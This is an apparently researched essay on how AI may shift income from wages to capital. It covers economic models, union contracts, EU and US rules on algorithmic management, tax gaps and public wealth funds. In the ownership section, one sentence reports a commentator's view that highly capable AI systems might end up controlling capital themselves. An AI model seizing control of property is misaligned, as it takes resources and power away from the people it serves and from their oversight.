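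- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth is much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- Machines can do everything within five years, and the collapse comes sooner.
- AI quickly automates a large block of tasks, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once firms have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

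The 5 and 20 years come from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. They are inputs to the simulations, so the results are not evidence of when AGI will arrive. The simulations also assume that all workers have the same skills. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns increasingly high wages while most people's labour loses much of its value.

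Restrepo finds that how wages change along the way depends on what is in short supply. If AI could already do a task but computing power is too scarce to use it, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of the workers it affects. In June 2026 the podcaster Patel noted that an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. This suggests computing power is now scarce, which is the better case for workers, but the shortage could end.

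### The elasticity of substitution on each side of 1

Many economists use a simpler model with just two inputs, labour and capital. The labour share then depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose labour starts with 60% of income and the amount of capital grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same:

| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Capital owners' total income | Labour share |
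|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×1.6 | ×2.4 | ×0.24 | 94% |
| 1 | ×2.5 | ×2.5 | ×2.5 | 60% |
| 2 | ×3.5 | ×1.9 | ×5.9 | 32% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, extra machines add little without extra people to run them. The return on each machine falls so far that owners as a group earn less than before. With an elasticity of 2, machines remain useful as their number grows, and most of the extra income goes to their owners. The wage still rises in every row, because more capital makes each worker more productive.

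Wages can fall in a model that separates AI from other equipment, such as the one in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*. If α, the weight of ordinary capital, is 0.33, more AI raises the wage but lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is between 1 and about 3.03. If α is 0.5, that range is only 1 to 2. With an elasticity of 2 and α = 0.33, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by 1.03%. Above the upper limit the wage falls, because AI then acts like extra workers who have to share the same buildings and equipment. The calculation assumes the amount of buildings and equipment stays fixed, and wages would do better if firms added more.

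The paper assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is well below the upper limit, citing estimates from 0.4 to about 1.3. But those estimates are for machines that need people to operate them. With AGI, the elasticity between a worker and a machine that does the same work is infinite.

### Trammell and Patel's argument

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, building more machines has made labour scarcer relative to capital, which has raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which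 found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States.

Once robots can build and run other robots, this correction stops, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Families that save more or invest better then grow ever richer than the rest, with no wages to slow the process. Suppose one family earns a 10% annual return on its wealth and saves 90% of that income, while another earns 8% and saves 60%. If the first starts with ten times as much wealth, it has about 71 times as much after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect inequality between countries to grow too. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment for underused workers, and that advantage disappears when equipment no longer needs workers.

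The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rising capital share would reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew without limit. For capital to grow without limit, the return on an additional machine must always exceed the return savers demand plus the machine's loss in value, however much capital there already is. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's chips obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, the return on hardware has to stay above 33% a year.

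A numerical example based on the last row of the table shows both sides of the dispute. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and initially earns 13.3% a year. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls as capital grows, but never below 5.3%. If equipment loses 5% of its value a year and savers want 4%, they stop adding capital when the return reaches 9%. The economy then has 4.8 times as much capital, wages are 47% higher and the labour share is 41%. But if AI doubled what every machine can produce, the return would never fall below 10.7%, so capital would grow forever and the labour share would fall towards zero.

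A range of plausible numbers leads to labour's share of income falling to zero, so Albrecht's description of that outcome as a "knife-edge" is too strong. His objection works better as a warning about timing, because the share could spend decades between 60% and zero while most people still live on wages. Albrecht's other route to zero is not quite right either. In Restrepo's model, machines are perfect substitutes for people, yet labour keeps its value, and its share vanishes only because computing power keeps growing.

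### Would people pay for human work?

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human. For example, a patient who generally prefers human therapists might still choose an AI that combines the skills of the world's best therapists and is available at any hour. But if customers specifically want a human to do the work, no amount of computing power can provide that, and the wage ceiling doesn't apply.

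In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects demand to grow for the "relational sector", meaning work whose value depends on who does it, such as nursing, teaching, childcare and hospitality. Much of this is working-class work. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now, because cheaper food left people with money for other things. Imas thinks cheap AI will similarly move spending towards human services. Richer households spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, compared with 21% for an AI-made print.

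There is little evidence that people would pay extra for work done by humans. An experiment on art is weak evidence about whether they would pay more for a human carer. Rich households buy meals served by people partly because there is seldom a machine alternative, so their spending doesn't show how much they value being served by a person.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell showed that even a mild taste for human work could eventually give workers most of all income. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1. People get tired of extra machine-made goods, so their price eventually falls faster than their quantity rises. If the supply of human work stays at 1 unit per person, the labour share is about 9% with 1 unit of machine-made goods, 52% with 5 units and 99% with 10.

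Trammell still expects human work to slow the fall in the labour share, not stop it. In the example, the range of machine-made goods is fixed, but in reality companies keep inventing new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses and yurts and spend everything on singers, without foreseeing cars and smartphones. Human concerts also compete for people's time with other entertainment, which AI may make far better. Even if some human work stays valuable, the income could go mostly to a few star performers.

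Imas also makes a limited claim, that labour's share may shrink but not to zero. In their conversation with Patel, both economists accepted that the outcome could go either way. Imas said nobody has the necessary data on how much more people would pay to keep a human in each service, or on how that amount changes as they get richer. Customers' choices between human and automated versions of the same service at different prices would be better evidence than any of the models.

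### Land, energy and who owns the machines

If land, energy or minerals are scarce, their owners could also receive some of the income that would otherwise go to capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed supply of such resources holds back growth and worsens the outlook for wages. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5% of world income today. They expect them to remain a minor factor for a long time, though they might eventually dominate. Workers could be worse off well before that if data centres and robot factories push up the price of land and electricity.

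Ownership matters more than any of this when wages are a small part of income. In the row of Restrepo's table where wages are 10% of income, owners receive $540,000 a year for every worker. If each household had one worker, and households owned computing power in the same proportions as they now own shares outside pension accounts, the average household in the poorer half would receive about $12,000 a year from computing power on top of its $60,000 wage. The average household in the richest 1% would receive about $27 million a year from it.

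The real split could be more unequal. Ordinary investors can't easily buy into private AI start-ups, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which aren't used to produce AI.

All these calculations assume that people will still own the machines and that the law will protect their property. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi doubts both assumptions and argues that AI systems able to do everything might end up controlling the capital themselves. Zvi also disputes that inequality would be a problem in itself if everyone were rich. A household's standard of living could rise while its share of income collapsed, but people without wages or property would depend on others' willingness to support them.

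## Ways to change the split

Governments, unions and firms can change who gains from AI in several ways. A union contract affects how a firm divides its income, a tax can change whether the firm prefers a person or a machine, and a public fund can pay people out of profits even if they never worked for the firm. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from earlier technologies, because their use with AI is only a few years old.

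### Union contracts

A firm can replace one employee far more easily than all of them at once, so employees usually get a larger share of the gain when they bargain together. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that allows AI but limits how studios can use it to cut pay:

- A studio cannot count AI-generated text as an existing script when it sets a writer's pay or credit.
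- It must tell writers when the material it gives them came from AI.
- Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to.

The first term matters because studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one. If an original script earns $100,000 and a rewrite $35,000, a studio without this term could generate a poor draft for a few dollars, hire a writer to fix it and save $65,000. The actors' contract of the same year applied similar logic to digital copies. If a studio makes a digital copy of an actor on a job and uses it with the actor's consent, it must pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.

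The unions renewed these contracts in 2026 without a strike. Actors ratified theirs in June with more than 90% of the vote, although only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to Dalton (2026), *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. Union leaders said the contract protects members against synthetic actors. It runs for four years instead of the usual three. The studios had asked for the extra year, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only once the studios had made it worthwhile.

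A union contract can protect the price of a script, but it can't make a studio order one. Directors ratified their own four-year deal during a Hollywood slump that Ray (2026) calls historic in *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*. Few American workers could win such terms, since only about 6% of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024.

Unions that block a machine altogether can also impose costs on other workers. Dockworkers on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts won a 62% raise over six years in their 2025 contract and kept a ban on fully automated port equipment. If that equipment would cost less than the value of what the dockworkers it replaced could produce in other jobs, the ban raises prices for everyone who buys imported goods.

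Severance pay lets a firm automate while compensating the workers who lose their jobs. In 2023, Las Vegas hotel workers won $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. That is small compared with the likely loss. The employee who moved from a $50-an-hour job to a $37 one loses about $26,000 a year, so the $20,000 paid for ten years' service would cover less than ten months of the loss.

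### Works councils and board seats

Many European employees have a say in company decisions without having to strike for it. Germany is a good place to test whether board seats raise pay, because a 1994 reform stopped requiring small, newly founded stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats, while slightly older ones had to keep them. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups in a 2021 study. Worker directors raised neither wages nor the labour share. Firms that had them invested more in equipment and outsourced less, which is evidence against the common claim that worker representation drives away investment. Giving workers half the seats instead of a third might have a different effect.

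Works councils, which represent staff inside a workplace, don't seem to keep technology out either. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely than similar ones without it to use robots and data analytics. This is a correlation, and firms that can afford robots may also be more likely to have councils.

Consultation seems to do more for working conditions than for pay. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consultation improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to generalise from, but the result fits the Nordic survey, in which algorithmic management did less harm to autonomy where employees had influence. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers need to bargain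 over a system's design, because being told about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

### European rules on automated management

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed law so far on software that manages people. It covers work arranged through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. A platform that controls someone's work has to treat that person as an employee unless it can prove otherwise. It also has to:

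- tell workers which main factors its automated decisions use, how much weight each has, and how their own behaviour affects the result;
- have a human being take any decision to suspend or close an account;
- give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks;
- consult workers' representatives before it introduces a system or changes it substantially, and pay for their expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country;
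- avoid using its systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

The right to a review could matter to many workers. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). About one in seven of those surveyed therefore lost access to work without having done anything wrong.

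EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before, listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed their laws. Haász (2026) adds Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Germany and Denmark had not published drafts. In the meantime, regulators can use older law, as the Dutch authorities did in August 2026 when they fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

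Laws also need to be enforced. Spain gave delivery riders employee status in 2021, but the largest company, Glovo, kept treating its riders as self-employed, according to EUobserver. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* describes a platform that made cosmetic changes and had faced no penalty a year after the law took effect. By the time Glovo announced in December 2024 that it would employ its Spanish riders, the authorities were pursuing it for hundreds of millions of euros.

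Human review can become a formality too. A supervisor with 300 flagged accounts to check in a day has less than two minutes for each. To prevent this, the directive requires reviewers to have the training and authority to override the software, and protects them from dismissal when they do.

The directive does not cover warehouses, call centres and other ordinary employers. The EU's data protection law does, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned most software that infers employees' emotions since February 2025. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's stricter duties for AI used in employment to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission also plans to propose a Quality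 Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. The vice-president responsible hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026, after which governments and the European Parliament would still have to agree on it.

### American state laws

US states have moved more slowly, and one has scaled back its law. Colorado passed the country's first broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It keeps requirements on notice, records and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). From 1 January 2027 it will apply to automated tools that employers use in decisions such as hiring, promotion and pay.

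California's legislature has twice passed a "No Robo Bosses Act" to stop employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill in October 2025, objecting that it would have made employers disclose even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software (Fisher Phillips, *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*). The second bill passed in August 2026. As of 3 September, it was awaiting Newsom's decision and would take effect on 1 July 2027 if signed (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

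These laws, like the European ones, will probably do more for dignity in Elizabeth Anderson's sense than for pay, because an employer that gives notice and allows review can still monitor as closely as before. Stricter limits might raise pay. In the Shapiro and Stiglitz example, stopping all firms from doubling the rate at which they catch slacking would preserve $2,500 a year of each worker's wage premium but prevent some hiring.

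### The tax gap between people and software

The US taxes labour more heavily than equipment that does the same work. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that taxes took 25.5 to 33.5% of what firms paid for labour in the 2010s. They put the tax rate on equipment and software at about 10%, falling to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In 2025 Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it.

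The gap can lead a firm to choose the more wasteful option. Suppose an employee needs $40 an hour after tax to do a job, and software that does the same job uses $50 of resources.

| | Employee | Software | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $40.00 | $50.00 | |
| Firm's cost with taxes of 28% and 5% | $55.56 | $52.63 | Software |
| Firm's cost with a tax of 17% on both | $48.19 | $60.24 | Employee |

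Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the best combination of taxes in their model would raise US employment by about 4% and the labour share by about 0.8 percentage points. The employment gain would be large, but the labour share gain would reverse less than a tenth of the fall since 2000. Both figures are model estimates, not measured results of an actual reform.

Equal taxes also make little difference when AI is much cheaper than people. If the software in the example used only $5 of resources, it would cost the firm $5.26 under the current rates and $6.02 under equal ones, so the employee would lose the job either way. The reform mainly prevents so-so automation. It is also hard to fund, because cutting payroll taxes removes money from Social Security, the public pension system, and raising taxes on equipment could slow investment in machines that help workers.

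### Taxes on capital and AI

How a tax on capital affects workers depends on whether investors can avoid it by building fewer machines. The next table uses the 100-task economy after automation, in which labour receives 57% of income. A tax adds 20% to the cost of using each machine, and the government gives all the revenue to workers. Machines are assumed to remain cheaper than people at their tasks.

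| | Wage | Payment from the tax, as % of the old wage | Worker's total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of machines stays the same | No change | +12.6% | +12.6% |
| Firms build fewer machines until the old return is restored | −12.9% | +11.0% | −1.9% |

In the first row the owners pay the tax. In the second they avoid it, workers have less equipment, and the tax revenue doesn't quite make up for their lower wages. A tax on existing data centres would at first have effects like those in the first row, but if owners expected it to be permanent, the effects would move towards those in the second over time.

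Profits above all costs are a better target for a tax. The AI supplier that charges $45 an hour for a service that costs it $5 would still want to sell it if the tax took half of the $40 profit. The objection is that companies spend heavily on research in the hope of such profits, so the tax could discourage future inventions. Governments also find it hard to separate these profits from an ordinary return on investment, and companies can move them to other countries.

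A tax on AI use is easier to collect but less precise, because it would fall equally on software that replaces a clerk and software that helps a nurse. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas from economists and others that included taxes on computing or on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Such a tax may be more useful as a temporary measure. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in a model that a tax on robots is worthwhile as long as people who trained for routine jobs are still working. The best rate falls to zero once those people have retired and younger workers have chosen other occupations.

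### Nine proposals for worker-friendly AI

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to influence which AI gets built. They argue that the market produces too little technology that makes workers' skills more valuable, and they propose nine remedies:

| Proposal | What governments would do | Who stands to gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Buy AI that supports staff | Teachers, care workers, pupils, patients |
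| Expertise | Create a federal AI advisory division | Agencies that buy or regulate AI |
| Grants | Fund research on how people and AI can work together | Workers who make decisions |
| Prizes | Reward firms for results instead of specifying a product | New developers |
| Taxes | Equalise the burden on hiring and equipment | Workers whom software barely undercuts |
| Competition | Scrutinise mergers and stop predatory pricing | Start-ups and customers |
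| Worker voice | Support input from unions and limit intrusive monitoring | Monitored workers |
| Expertise theft | Give people rights over work that trains AI | Creators and skilled staff |
| Licensing | Let less-trained staff do more with AI's help | Nurse practitioners, paralegals, customers |

Buying power is probably the strongest of these tools. US government insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers 92% of school spending. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records from about 10% of American hospitals to nearly all of them in less than a decade. Governments can get a technology adopted this way, but they may not choose one that workers like. Many doctors complain that the records added paperwork.

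Research grants look like a weak way to change the split. Acemoglu and colleagues think the nearly $3 billion a year that the federal government spent on AI research between 2022 and 2024 is enough to make a difference. But Alphabet alone planned to spend up to about 70 times as much on buildings and equipment in 2026. Grants could still matter for subjects that companies neglect, such as how to design AI that helps people learn.

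Gans objects that most of the nine policies are sensible ideas the economists would support anyway, with no clear link to a market failure. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that officials lack the knowledge to pick the right technologies. Cash machines, for example, were expected to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more and moved tellers into customer service.

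The market failures the paper names include rent dissipation, in which firms automate jobs because those jobs pay above the market rate. A firm in conflict with its union may also buy machines to weaken the union, and developers tend to keep selling the kind of automation they already know how to sell. Rent dissipation is a good reason to change taxes and strengthen workers' bargaining position, neither of which requires officials to predict what a tool will do. It is a much weaker reason to choose particular products, where the need for such predictions is a strong objection.

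Some proposals could also hurt the people they are meant to help. Looser licensing would let nurse practitioners compete with doctors, but it could remove the certification rules that protect aircraft mechanics. American employers usually own the copyright in what their staff produce, so stronger copyright would mostly benefit employers unless the new rights belonged to workers.

### Profit sharing and employee shares

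Profit sharing gives employees part of the gain without separate wage negotiations, but firms may recover the money by holding down basic pay. In the early 1990s, France extended compulsory profit sharing from firms with more than 100 employees to those with more than 50. Elio Nimier-David, David Sraer and David Thesmar found that the change raised the labour share of the newly covered firms by 1.8 percentage points and lowered the profit share by 1.4. Investment and productivity did not change. Less skilled workers' total pay rose, while more skilled workers' total pay stayed the same, apparently because firms held down their basic pay.

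This is some of the best evidence for any of the measures, though it concerns ordinary firms before AI. The main limit is that employees share only the profits their own employer keeps. If competition passes the gain to customers, or the AI supplier takes it, call-centre agents get nothing from it. Agents who have been replaced don't get a share either.

Employee shares have the same limits, and an employee with $50,000 in the employer's shares can lose both job and savings if the firm fails. A fund that holds shares in many companies avoids this risk.

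### Public wealth funds

A public fund benefits residents whether or not they work. Norway's fund, which invests the state's oil income abroad, was worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about $360,000 per inhabitant. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or nearly $11,000 per person. The money goes into the general budget, so Norwegians receive it as public services and lower taxes.

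Alaska pays its residents cash from an oil fund. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no effect on the share of people in work, though many economists would expect people to work less. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The payments depend on politicians, and fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. They are also small, and people might respond differently to an income large enough to live on.

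Both funds grew out of oil that the state owned or taxed heavily. Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits. An AI fund would need its own source of money. Buying shares at the market price would transfer little to the public, because the price already includes the profits investors expect. The public would gain mainly if AI companies did better than investors expected, and would lose if they did worse. A government that wanted to redistribute AI profits would have to tax them or obtain shares below their market price. Anthropic's list also included national wealth funds with stakes in AI, as an idea for a future with much faster economic change.

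The amounts would be modest at first. A 5% stake in Anthropic at its first-day value of $1.75 trillion would be worth about $257 per American. At Norway's 3% rate, it would pay each person about $8 a year. Matching Norway's fund per person would take about $120 trillion, or four years of US national income. The United States has started on a smaller scale with a 2025 law that puts $1,000 in a stock market index fund for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 5% return after inflation, each account would grow to about $2,400 by age 18.

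### A small gain and a large one

The importance of each measure depends on how much AI raises output. The next table uses the example firm with 100 staff and a $0.2m AI subscription. It assumes the firm can sell everything it makes at the old price and wages stay fixed unless the measure changes them. With wages fixed, profit rises by $0.2m if output rises 5%, and by $3.8m if output rises 50%.

| Measure, applied separately | Output +5% | Output +50% | Who receives it |
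|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract that keeps the labour share at 75% | $1,500 each | $28,500 each | Staff |
| Sharing 10.5% of the extra profit, about the French average | $210 each | $3,990 each | Staff |
| Tax of 20% on the extra profit | $40,000 | $760,000 | Government |
| Public fund that owns 10% of the firm | $20,000 | $380,000 | All residents |

A strong contract gives employees the most in both cases. But with a large gain, the firm might be unable to sell 50% more. It could then make the old quantity with 67 people. Neither the contract nor profit sharing would pay the other 33, though the tax and the fund could. AI that raises output per worker by half may also be able to do much of the work during a strike, which would weaken the union when it has the most to win.

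Equal taxes on people and software, by contrast, protect the most jobs when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Monitoring rules help people who still have jobs, whatever the size of the productivity gain. Looser licensing could help newcomers and customers even when a tool is only moderately good.

If the gain is small, contracts and taxing hiring more fairly would do more for most workers than a public fund, which would have little to distribute. If AI eventually does nearly all work, taxes and ownership will matter most. But a fund takes decades to build, so a government that waits until wages have fallen would have to buy its shares from the people who already own them.
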